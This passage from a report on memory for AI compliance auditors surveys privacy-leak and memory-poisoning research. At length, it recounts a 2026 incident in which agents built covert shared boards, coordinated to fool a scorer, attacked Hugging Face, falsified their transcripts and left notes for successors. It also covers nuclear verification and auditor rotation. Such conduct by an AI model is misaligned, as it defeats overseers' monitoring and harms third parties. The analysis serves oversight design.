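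In the monthly audit, the laboratory gives the auditor the figure for Model K so that the auditor can check compliance with the 100-unit limit. The auditor serves that purpose by using the March figure to check the same laboratory in April, but not by mentioning it while auditing a competitor.

The CIMemories benchmark tests whether language models respect such norms when they use stored memories. Mireshghallah and colleagues invented ten people and used a language model to write details about events in their lives, such as a divorce or a promotion. Each person has about 147 details, about areas such as health, money and legal matters. The researchers also wrote 49 tasks, each with a purpose and a recipient, such as applying to a bank officer for a loan.

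To decide which details belonged in which message, the researchers had GPT-5 label each pairing of a detail and a task ten times from each of three viewpoints: someone very protective of privacy, someone pragmatic and someone unconcerned. They kept a label only if all the answers agreed. An average task had about 7 details that the message needed and 84 that it should leave out.

The model under test received all of a person's memories and one task, and wrote the message. Another model checked which details the message stated explicitly. The benchmark has two scores:

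- Violations are the share of details that the model revealed at least once in a task where it should have withheld them. Details that were never inappropriate don't count.
- Completeness is the average share of the necessary details that the model included.

| Model | Violations over five attempts at each task | Completeness |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
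| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

The violation score is strict because a single disclosure counts, however often the model withholds the detail. A detail that a model reveals in 5% of its messages has about a 23% chance of appearing at least once in five messages.

### Forty tasks

When the researchers ran each task once, GPT-5's violations rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. Violations reached 25.1% when they ran each task five times, because GPT-5 leaked different details in response to the same prompt.

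GPT-5's score rises with use because it counts everything the model has ever revealed. The model had the same memories in every task and carried nothing over between them, so it did not become more careless over time. A cumulative count is still reasonable, since a recipient can't unlearn a secret. In the benchmark, a landlord learns one detail and a bank officer another, whereas a regulator would receive all twelve of the auditor's reports and could combine the details in them.

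A second experiment gives better evidence that a larger memory is itself a problem. Mireshghallah and colleagues kept the number of necessary details constant and gradually added details that the message should leave out. GPT-5's violations rose steadily, while its completeness stayed the same.

Models often chose the right subject but revealed too much about it. In messages to a financial aid office, GPT-5 included 82% of the necessary financial details but revealed 14% of those it should have withheld. An AI auditor might make the same mistake, because nearly everything in a set of compute records concerns the same subject. Telling GPT-5 to put privacy first reduced violations but made the messages less complete.

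These models are now old, but newer ones make similar mistakes. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) gave models everything known about a workplace decision and asked them to pick out only what the decision required. GPT-6 Astra shared 19% of the inappropriate items, and Claude Fable 5.1 shared 40%. GPT-5.6 Sol shared only 0.2% of the personal details unrelated to the task, but 43% of the items that merely looked relevant.

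Targeted training may reduce inappropriate disclosures. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small model inappropriately revealed about 26% of the CIMemories details over 48 tasks before such training and less than 5% after it. But *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model to be helpful can make it worse at judging when to use its memories.

An auditor whose report is limited to the four permitted codes could not include a figure from memory in it. But if the auditor remembered a competitor's records, it could reveal a figure from them when asking the laboratory for missing files.

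### Notes that are harmless one at a time

*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies secrets that no single note contains. In one session, a user mentions the date of an appointment. In another, she gives the code she used to book it, and a third session includes a public directory showing that the code stands for a counselling programme. An agent that later writes her a packing list for the appointment may reveal where she is going and why.

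The researchers built 288 such cases and tested six memory systems on them, using the same small model to write the answers. The model disclosed the whole secret in 6% to 14% of cases, depending on the memory system. It did so in 23% of cases when it had the full conversations in its context, and never when it had no history. It disclosed less with the memory systems than with the full conversations partly because the memory systems left out some of the records.

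An auditor's notes could combine in the same way. Suppose the auditor records in March that Project Heron has paused, in April that its chips have moved to Project Kite, and in May that Kite will finish in August. A competitor who read all three notes could infer that the laboratory had dropped one line of research and estimate when its replacement would be ready.

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a growing memory makes an agent less safe when nobody is attacking it. The researchers first ran agents on old emails from Enron. Violations rose over time, even for an agent with no memory, because the emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse. The researchers therefore gave agents the same requests with shorter and longer memories, and counted only violations that an agent without memory did not commit. These still tended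 to increase as the memory grew.

In one example, an assistant had read two emails offering employees severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000, and its memory summarised them as a range. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000, which no email had authorised. In another example, a programming agent wrote a note about how to run a routine check, followed the note in a later session, and exposed passwords.

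The programming agent shows how a plan can carry over between tasks by accident. Neither session had a harmful goal, but the first changed what the second did. Similarly, an auditor in March could save a convenient method for clearing "evaluation" jobs, and the auditor in April could follow it without noticing that the jobs had changed.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also built a monitor that inspects retrieved memories before the agent answers. It caught 97% to 98% of the memory-related violations in requests it had not seen before. Those figures do not measure how often it flags harmless answers, and frequent false alarms would make it hard to use in an audit.

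### Extraction, false entries and deletion

People can also try to extract private memories from an agent. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) reports that 30 prompts recovered 50 private queries from one agent's memory of 200 records and 26 from another's. An official who can ask the auditor follow-up questions might be able to extract memories this way, but an outsider who can receive only one of four codes could not.

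False entries are a more serious problem for the monthly audit. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studied documents and web pages that trick an assistant into saving a false memory. The trick worked up to 99.8% of the time on GPT-5.5. When an assistant retrieved the false memory, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of evaluations. The overall success rate also depends on how often the assistant retrieves the false memory.

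The laboratory writes most of what the auditor reads, so it has many chances to plant such an entry. A stateless auditor that accepted a false statement in March would start April without it, but an auditor with memory might save "inspectors have already verified this laboratory's evaluation jobs" and check those jobs less strictly for the rest of the year. Limiting the auditor's output to four codes would not help, because the false memory would lead it to choose the wrong code.

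Deletion is less reliable than users might expect. Jarin and colleagues deleted all memories and chat histories, waited 48 hours and asked the assistants directly for the details. In accounts where users had not asked the assistant to remember anything, ChatGPT still gave the right answer 27% of the time, Claude 0.6% and Gemini never, though Gemini revealed some details when asked other kinds of questions. The researchers had chosen unusual details to reduce the chance of lucky guesses, but the test covered only two fictional people.

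With memory switched on, Gemini also put saved details into emails to other people in 32% of tests, and 71% of the details appeared in at least one email. An auditor's operator would therefore have to restrict the auditor's tools as well as its reports.

### What memory buys

An auditor that spends hours on one month's records may need working notes. These do not break the ban on persistent memory if the operator deletes them when the task ends.

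Gupta and colleagues tested notes of this kind with several GPT-5.6 Sol agents working together, and erased the notes after each run. Giving each agent a private notebook and access to a shared one raised the share of necessary information they gathered by 14 to 25 percentage points. But it also raised the rate at which information reached the wrong users from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on how strongly the prompt stressed privacy. Agents auditing different laboratories at once would need separate notebooks, even if the audits lasted only an afternoon.

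Memory helps most when a later step depends on something specific from an earlier one. *Leto* is a memory system that its developers tested on chains of linked tasks. *Leto* (2026) reports that in shopping, the system's gain over an agent without memory grew from 1.3 percentage points at the first purchase to 7.3 at the sixth. In search, the gain grew from zero at the first question to about 14 points at the eighth, while most of the other memory systems gained almost nothing. Even *Leto* completed only 18% of the chains across five kinds of task.

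*What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) found the same dependence on relevance. On questions that a particular memory helped to answer, accuracy rose from 11.5% without the memory to 46% with it. This gain was about 33 points larger than the gain on similar questions where the memory was not relevant.

Memory can also help an agent learn from a failed attempt. In *MemGUI-Bench* (2026), an agent that operates phone apps solved 50% of single-app tasks on its first try and 79% within three tries. Some of that increase may come from the extra tries, though most agents without this kind of memory did not improve after the first attempt.

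The largest test in ordinary work comes from GitHub, a company that hosts software projects. Its coding assistant, Copilot, saves facts about each project. According to GitHub's own figures, reported in Blockchain.News' *GitHub Copilot Gains Cross-Agent Memory System in Public Preview*, developers accepted 90% of the assistant's proposed changes with memory and 83% without it.

In other tests, memory helped only a little or made performance worse. *Persistent Memory and Iterative Improvement in an LLM Agent for Chinese-Character Drawing* (2026) reports that free-form notes raised first-attempt success by 4.6 points, while a second memory design raised it by 2.8 points, which could easily be due to chance. In *AdMem* (2026), an agent that saved procedures from its past successes did worse than one without memory in seven of eight areas. That test used one model and one run of each version,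 so the exact count might differ in a repeat test.

Memory should help with problems like the training run split between March and April, which the April auditor cannot solve without the figure of 60 units. There is much less reason to expect a gain when the auditor checks a single month's total. A memory of how earlier auditors reached their verdicts might even make its judgement worse. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from a few specific facts, which the regulator can supply without letting the auditor decide what to remember.

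### Rules between a full ban and free memory

| Rule | Would the April auditor catch the split training run? | What researchers or companies have tried |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | Only if someone gives it the March figure | Researchers use agents without memory as the comparison in many experiments |
| Memory limited to one laboratory | Yes, if the March auditor saved the figure | GitHub uses a similar rule for software projects |
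| Notes that a person approves | Yes, if the reviewer lets the figure through | Apparently no direct test |
| Findings without inspected data | No | Yang and colleagues tested a related method on personal assistants |

Banning memory entirely prevents every disclosure that depends on it, but can make an agent much less useful. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, the model without history declined all or part of the request in 53% of its answers, compared with at most 10% for the models that used retrieved memories.

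GitHub's rule for Copilot is the closest working example of memory limited to one site. According to GitHub (2026), Copilot can create memories about a project only from the work of people allowed to change it, and can use them only in tasks on that project. It also checks each memory against the current code. In the audit, a similar rule would keep one laboratory's secrets out of the inspection of a competitor, but a laboratory that planted a false entry could still influence every later audit of itself.

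GitHub explains that the memories expire after 28 days unless an agent finds one useful and saves it again. A 28-day limit would be slightly too short for the monthly audit, because an entry saved on 31 March would disappear on 28 April, just before the next auditor needed it.

Separate stores may not be enough if the agent can use outside tools. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) found that existing ways of isolating memories failed to prevent leaks through such tools. An auditor with memory should therefore have only the tools it needs to read the records and return a code.

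Nobody seems to have tested human approval of what enters the memory, though it sounds safer. GitHub says administrators of Copilot's business versions can view and delete user preferences, but only after Copilot has saved them. If the auditor's review page were as incomplete as ChatGPT's, the reviewer would miss many of the notes. The operator would have to build the system so that only the text on the reviewer's screen could enter the memory.

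The reviewer would also have to compare each note with all the earlier ones, because the notes about Heron and Kite look harmless one at a time. It is hard to say who should review the notes. A regulator's official would learn the secrets in them. A laboratory employee would already know the secrets, but would have an incentive to delete the auditor's suspicions.

A study by Yang and colleagues provides a partial test of the rule that notes may contain findings but no inspected data. They masked or blurred the personal details in an assistant's memories. With one memory system, this reduced disclosure of the secret from 14% of cases to zero, but it also reduced task completion from 20% to 5%. The model with no history had completed 13% of tasks, so the masked memories appear to have been worse for completing tasks than no memories.

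Two other methods did less damage to the agent's usefulness. Replacing the names that linked records to the same person reduced disclosure from 14% to 6% and barely changed the share of tasks completed, although answers to some kinds of task became less helpful. Having a second model remove private details from the finished answer stopped disclosure in that system and raised task completion to 28%. Most of that increase came from tasks that required the answer to leave out unrelated personal information. Filtering answers also leaves the full memory in storage, where a thief or a court could obtain it.

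In the audit, a strict version of this rule would let the March auditor save "complied" but not "Model K: 60 units", which the April auditor needs. The parties could allow that one figure and nothing else, recorded like a row in the ledger of 50 jobs. That would leave no room for a planted instruction, although a wrong figure in March would still make April's total wrong.

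## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident: isolated agents that shared messages

The case for short-lived AI auditors assumes that the operator can remove every place where an auditor could leave a note for its successor, and that separate instances then cannot pursue a common plan. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents at OpenAI found a shared place to write and pursued a common plan, although OpenAI had meant each of them to work alone. Many of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

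The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own technical report. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

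OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which could run for days. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do without them.

The isolation failed. On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on its task left a request for help in an internal service that other agents could reach. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack, which reached parts of Hugging Face's internal systems.

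METR attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI says it trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

### The motive for the attack

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

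The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden codes without solving the tasks. But some had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would also read their transcripts, the records of what they had done, and fail any agent that had cheated. They began looking for ways to fool this scorer. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

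METR had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The system labeled 97 as interested in the scorer, and about 60 as mainly motivated by that interest. It labeled about 30 others as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' transcripts. METR did not check these labels closely, and the two motives are hard to separate. OpenAI emphasizes the search for solutions more, though it also describes the agents' efforts to satisfy the scorer.

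OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its code, so the agents could have passed with the codes they already had. Hundreds of them spent days on a problem that did not exist, partly because the same mistake kept appearing on the board. An auditor that reads its predecessors' notes could pick up a false belief in the same way, even if nobody planted it.

### Work that passed from one agent to another

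About ten hours after the board began, a new agent introduced itself and asked for the notes of the agent that had started the board. The two had the same task, but the new agent had a much larger computing budget. The first agent posted a file of its findings and unfinished projects. The new agent divided the work into several projects and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found nine that had received work that originated with the new agent.

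The two agents overlapped, so this was not quite a case of a plan surviving the instance that began it. The resets are closer to such a case. An agent's machine sometimes returned to an earlier state, which erased the agent's recent memory but left its messages on the board. Agents apparently started backing up their notes there for this reason. After one reset, an agent found messages it had written but did not remember sending.

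On 19 July, agents based on a different model, in a separate test, found files that earlier agents had left in the shared service. According to OpenAI, they used these files to regain administrator access to the service. They could build on the earlier agents' work without running at the same time or sharing the same weights.

A shared place to write can therefore replace memory inside a model. Whether an auditor is stateless depends on everything it can access, because a model with no memory feature may still be part of a system that retains information.

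Deleting the messages had not solved the problem either. Agents had built an earlier board in May and June. When OpenAI rebuilt the shared service in early July, it kept the old storage for its investigation but started the new service empty. Agents were exchanging messages again by 8 July. OpenAI thinks the habit grew out of training in which models worked together through an approved tool. In rare cases, they also learned to use improvised channels, and training reinforced this habit in their weights, which clearing the board did not change.

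Shutting agents down seemed to slow the attack. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, for reasons METR could not determine. They included all eleven that METR identified as the attack's main coordinators. Activity then fell sharply, even though the board remained. By then the attack had also produced nothing useful about the scorer, so the shutdown may not explain the whole decline.

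### Helping agents that came later

Some agents on the board tried to help others even though their own runs would soon end. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, because the results could help the others. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated before agreeing to such an experiment, then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Some agents also arranged for information about the scoring to reach the board after their own runs had finished.

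In METR's sample of 100, only 21 agents gave helping others as a reason for joining the attack. But a plan that runs across instances needs only a few willing to contribute, and an auditor has little to lose by contributing when its task is almost over.

Other agents did little to stop the plan. Of 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. OpenAI describes some that refused because they considered the attack unethical. But METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did. An operator could not count on an April auditor to report a suspicious note it found from March.

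### How far this applies to audits

The incident shows that separate instances can pursue a common plan. It is much weaker evidence about how often AI auditors would try to. These agents ran at the same time, their task was to break into software, and many could not finish it honestly. An auditor that reads compute records once a month has no other agents working beside it and can usually answer the question it is given.

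The test also ran without the instructions and controls that OpenAI uses in its products. When OpenAI later added its usual ChatGPT instructions and software to the same kind of test, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. Agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board, so a short audit should carry less risk than a run of several days.

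In May 2025, Anthropic reported that outside testers had seen an early version of Claude Opus 4 leave hidden notes for future instances of itself.

### No shared place to write

OpenAI had provided the shared service to let agents install software, not store notes. An operator enforcing a rule against persistent memory would have missed the service if they had checked only the features labelled "memory". For the monthly audit, the operator has to list everything that one instance can change and a later one can read.

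The operator could test this list by having one instance leave a random code wherever it can and having another look for it. This would miss any hiding place that neither instance tried. A safer design would start each audit on a freshly wiped machine with its software already installed, no network connection and no access to anything an earlier auditor could have changed. OpenAI took a similar step after the incident by removing the shared service from this research environment.

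### Accounting for every output

Closing one channel may not stop agents from sharing messages. Some agents set up a different board about five hours before the main one, and others exchanged files through outside companies. METR believes the main board carried most of the communication, but its copy is incomplete.

Messages can also be very short. METR noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed to contain too little information to make sense. METR suggests that the agents shared a lot of context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. This fits Schroeder de Witt's warning that a sender and a recipient with enough shared knowledge need very few bits to communicate.

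The message that started the main board was 47 characters long. A string of 47 letters, digits and underscores can carry about 245 bits. An auditor limited to the four permitted codes, at two bits a month, would need about ten years to send that much.

However, the auditor outputs more than the codes. Suppose the March auditor asks the laboratory for a missing file in plain English, and an employee saves the request with the compute records. In April the new auditor reads those records, including its predecessor's request. The March auditor can now influence the April auditor, even though the auditor has no memory and nobody has broken into anything. The operator therefore has to record every request and error message as well as the verdict, and keep them out of later auditors' input.

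### Records that outlive the instances

METR could reconstruct the incident only because OpenAI still had the records. The investigators received a copy of the board with about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. In a random sample of 100 messages, they could identify a likely author, or an agent whose script had probably sent the message, for 99.

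METR first worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later estimated held only about 30% of the activity related to the attack. METR did not discover that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts until it received the larger set. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, an agent had made it look as though a command had done something it hadn't. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, and it could not rule out subtler ones.

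Hashing an auditor's transcript would not expose this, because a false entry has a valid hash too. Equipment that the auditor cannot alter should therefore record the auditor's actions, much as the network taps in Cankaya's design record a data centre's traffic from outside.

Reading the records was also difficult. METR used about $400,000 in computing credits and had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, although agents running the same model had taken part in the attack. The AI analysts made mistakes and often accepted the point of view of the agent they were studying. METR did not catch any of them lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed. A regulator reviewing an AI auditor's transcripts should use a different model from the auditor's and have people check a sample.

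According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigations of such incidents to examine whether different instances colluded. Nobody could answer that question about an AI auditor if the operator had deleted its transcripts after each task. But keeping the transcripts would also preserve much of what the auditor read, including the laboratory's secrets.

The laboratory could keep the transcripts and give the regulator their hashes, or the parties could use sealed logs. Either method can preserve the evidence without giving later auditors a memory, as long as no auditor can open the files. But both methods mean giving up the aim that an audit should leave no trace.

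Somebody also has to act on the records. An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert traced the activity to an improvised board and decided the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI had software for monitoring its models' reasoning but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

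OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity that triggered a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A monthly audit leaves more time for review. Someone whom both the laboratory and the regulator trust, and who has the authority to postpone the audit, could review the March transcript before the April auditor starts.

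## Lost continuity in human oversight: the IAEA in Iran and rotated auditors

METR could reconstruct the July attack because OpenAI had kept the agents' transcripts, though old records are not always enough. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, still has its files on Iran, and its inspectors can remember what they saw there. But it has been unable to update most of those files since June 2025, and it no longer knows where Iran's enriched uranium is.

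Company audits can have the opposite problem. When a company changes its accounting firm, the books survive, but the people examining them are new.

### How inspectors keep track of nuclear material

Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons have to declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is. Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that inspectors regularly check these declarations by measuring material, comparing buildings with their declared layouts and watching the sites. They concentrate on uranium and plutonium because getting material that can explode is the hardest step in making a bomb. Both metals are also fairly rare and give off radiation, which makes them easier to track than most materials.

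The basic tool is an account, much like a bank statement. Suppose a store starts the month with 100 kg of uranium, receives 30 kg and sends out 20 kg. It should then hold 110 kg. If inspectors measure 109.8 kg, they have to decide whether measurement error explains the missing 0.2 kg. The measured figure becomes the starting figure for the next month, so each check depends on the one before it.

Seals and cameras save inspectors from measuring everything again on each visit. An inspector who weighs a drum in March can close it with a seal that shows damage if anyone opens it. If the seal is intact in April, she can rely on the March weight. Cameras record what happens between visits at doors and equipment that people have to use.

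All this produces continuity of knowledge. According to Financial Express' *Where is Iran's enriched uranium?*, inspectors lose it when monitoring has stopped for so long that they can no longer verify where material has moved, how it is stored or what condition it is in.

How long a gap in inspections is too long depends on the material. The Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks on highly enriched uranium. Iran's stock of uranium enriched up to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade, grew by 32.3 kg in the roughly four weeks before the attacks of June 2025. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, has said the full stock of 440.9 kg could be enough for up to ten bombs, or about 44 kg each. If the stock kept growing at that pace, missing one monthly check would leave inspectors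 unsure about roughly three-quarters of a bomb's worth of new material.

### The records that Iran broke in 2021 and 2022

Under a 2015 nuclear deal, Iran let the IAEA monitor both its uranium and the workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran began dropping its commitments a year later and stopped carrying them out altogether in February 2021.

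At first the IAEA hoped to keep its record intact. Crisis Group quotes Grossi telling the agency's board that Iran had not answered requests for access to the monitoring equipment and that his confidence in maintaining continuity of knowledge had recently fallen significantly. He treated continuity as something that weakens over time and thought Iran could still stop the decline by acting immediately.

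In June 2022 Iran removed all the surveillance and monitoring equipment connected with the nuclear deal. As a result, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency permanently lost continuity of knowledge about the production and stocks of centrifuges, two of their main parts, heavy water (used in some reactors) and uranium ore concentrate.

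Inspectors were still visiting the enrichment plants, so they could count the centrifuges installed there. Just before the 2025 attacks, three plants held more than 20,000. But inspectors could not tell from this count how many others the workshops had made. If Iran had secretly built 3,000 more and later declared 1,000 of them, inspectors could have counted those 1,000 in storage and found nothing wrong. They lacked a record of production, and workshop activity that went unfilmed in 2022 cannot be recorded afterward.

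### After the attacks of June 2025

The uranium record broke off suddenly. Inspectors visited the underground plant at Fordow on 10 June 2025 and a pilot plant at Natanz on 11 June. Israel began bombing nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States joined the bombing on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections for safety reasons and withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. On 2 July, Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

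The agency could still make a good estimate of how much enriched uranium Iran had on the day the bombing started. It combined Iran's declarations with recent inspections and its knowledge of how fast the plants worked, and arrived at a total of 9,874.9 kg. This included 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%, the most sensitive material. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of that, so only 8 kg was estimated.

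This figure is still the one that officials quote, but it describes 13 June 2025. In the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report from June, the agency could provide no information on the stockpile's current size, composition or whereabouts. Nor could it verify:

- whether Iran had suspended enrichment
- whether Iran had suspended reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used fuel
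- whether Iran had suspended its heavy-water projects
- how many centrifuges and related machines Iran had.

Inspections had partly recovered before this. In November 2025, Grossi told the board that inspectors were back in Iran and had visited many of the sites the attacks had not affected (IAEA, 2025). The Associated Press later overlooked these visits when it said that inspectors had inspected only the Bushehr power plant since the June 2025 attacks. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the agency stopped its inspections a second time. By June 2026, inspectors had returned only to Bushehr, whose three units are among Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities.

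Satellite images fill some of the gap. In February 2026 the agency reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 20% and 60%. The images could not show whether the vehicles were moving uranium, clearing rubble or doing something else. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that Grossi described a "widespread impression" in June that the stockpile was still at Isfahan. That impression may well be right, but it is much weaker evidence than an intact seal.

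The agency has no earlier record to restore for one site. Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day. Iran later said that this plant had also been attacked. The agency offered to examine the design documents in Tehran instead, but in November 2026 it still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

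In its report of 13 November 2026, the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), which published a Persian text of the report, points out that this does not prove any diversion took place. On 18 November, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026), Grossi said the agency had been without continuity of knowledge over the uranium at the affected sites for about 18 months. He had said in October that there was no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the damaged plants, which makes large-scale enrichment there since the attacks less likely.

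### What a new baseline would need

The IAEA treats the uranium differently from the centrifuges. It says the loss of knowledge about uranium "urgently needs to be addressed", which implies that inspectors can still do something about it. Uranium is a physical stock, so they can measure it again if Iran shows it to them.

Iran would first have to report on the damaged plants and the material they held. Its safeguards agreement, the treaty under which it accepts inspections, requires this report without delay. Inspectors would then need access to measure the material and check whether the buildings still match their declared designs. They could use the new measurement to start a new account of the material.

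The new account would not necessarily explain the gap. Suppose inspectors found 420 kg of the most highly enriched uranium, about 21 kg less than the old estimate. The missing uranium could be under collapsed concrete, or someone could have taken it. Finding all 440.9 kg would be much more reassuring, but the agency would still have to rule out new production elsewhere.

Checking known sites is also not enough to find hidden ones. In a review of past nuclear inspections, Baker finds that the IAEA's older system, which concentrated on declared sites, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. An agreement called the Additional Protocol strengthens that system by giving inspectors access to more places and information, and Baker knows of no major failure under it. Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021. The agency says it cannot give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared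 material until Iran applies the protocol again.

Politics has blocked even the first steps. Iran and the IAEA agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo in September 2025, but Iran declared the agreement over in November. In June 2026, Presidents Trump and Pezeshkian signed a memorandum under which a final deal could have had Iran dilute its enriched uranium on site while the IAEA watched. Three weeks later, Trump declared the memorandum over. Under such a deal, inspectors could have confirmed that Iran diluted all the uranium it presented, but they would have needed a baseline to tell whether it had presented everything.

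*UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that the IAEA now proposes "incremental steps" towards normal inspections. Iran says talks on monitoring cannot go ahead while the United States threatens to attack again. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that at the board's meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling.

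Secrecy is part of the dispute. The United States has offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran wrote to the agency stressing that nobody must disclose or misuse what inspectors learn. A country that expects further bombing has reason to fear a record of where its uranium is. An inspection system that kept only its verdict might ease this fear, but inspectors would lose the records they need.

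### When the books survive but the auditor is new

Listed companies pay accounting firms to audit their published accounts. A firm that has audited the same client for twenty years knows the business well, but it may trust the managers too much or worry about losing the fee. Some governments therefore make companies change auditors after a fixed period.

The US Congress considered such a rule after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, and asked its research and audit office, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), to study it. The GAO's *Public Accounting Firms* (2003) relied largely on surveys of the larger accounting firms and of Fortune 1000 companies, the largest in America by revenue. About 79% of both groups believed that changing firms raised the risk of a failed audit in the early years, while the new firm was still learning how the company worked. Most of the accounting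 firms expected the first year's audit to cost over 20% more than later ones.

The GAO concluded that compulsory rotation might not be the most efficient way to make auditors more independent, given the cost and the loss of institutional knowledge. But the accounting firms and companies it surveyed had an interest in the result, because the firms would have lost long-standing clients and the companies would have paid much of the cost. The surveys are therefore better evidence of what practitioners expected than of what rotation would have done.

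*Auditor Tenure and Audit Reporting Failures* (Geiger and Raghunandan, 2002) examined whether the last audit reports of 117 American companies that went bankrupt between 1996 and 1998 had warned that the company might not survive. Auditors were more likely to have omitted this warning in the early years of working for a client.

*Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Carcello and Nagy, 2004) compared companies that regulators had cited for fraud between 1990 and 2001 with companies that had not been cited. Fraud was more likely in an auditor's first three years, and the study found no evidence that it became more likely after a long relationship. *Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports* (Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds, 2002) found a similar pattern in ordinary accounts. Their quality was lower when the auditor had served for two or three years than for four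 to eight, and it did not fall after nine.

These results fit the idea that auditors need time to learn, but most of the companies had chosen when to change auditors. A company with something to hide may dismiss an auditor who asks too many questions, or an auditor may leave a client that looks risky. In either case, the next auditor's first years would look bad even if familiarity with the client made no difference.

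### Evidence from compulsory rotation

Italy has required listed companies to change auditors since the 1970s. An accounting firm can serve three terms of three years and then has to leave, whether or not the client is in trouble. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, used this rule to study the drawbacks of forced changes.

Newly hired audit firms worked about 17% more hours than normal in the first year but charged about 16% less, presumably to win the client, so they earned about 28% less per hour. Their later fee increases more than made up for the discount. Despite the extra hours in the first year, audit quality was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years.

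A second Italian study, *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, 2016), suggests another explanation for the later improvement. It found better audit quality in the third and final term than in the first two. By then the auditor knows the company, but it has no chance of reappointment, so it has less reason to please the managers. These two effects are hard to separate under the Italian rule because they occur at the same time.

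Long relationships between auditors and clients can also do harm. In a study of Australian companies, *Audit Partner Tenure and Audit Quality* (2006), Carey and Simnett found that partners who had led a client's audit for more than seven years were less likely to warn that a struggling client might fail. In *Auditor Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery* (2018), Singer and Zhang found that companies with longer-serving audit firms took longer to discover and correct errors in their accounts. One possible reason is that auditors are slow to see errors in figures they accepted the year before.

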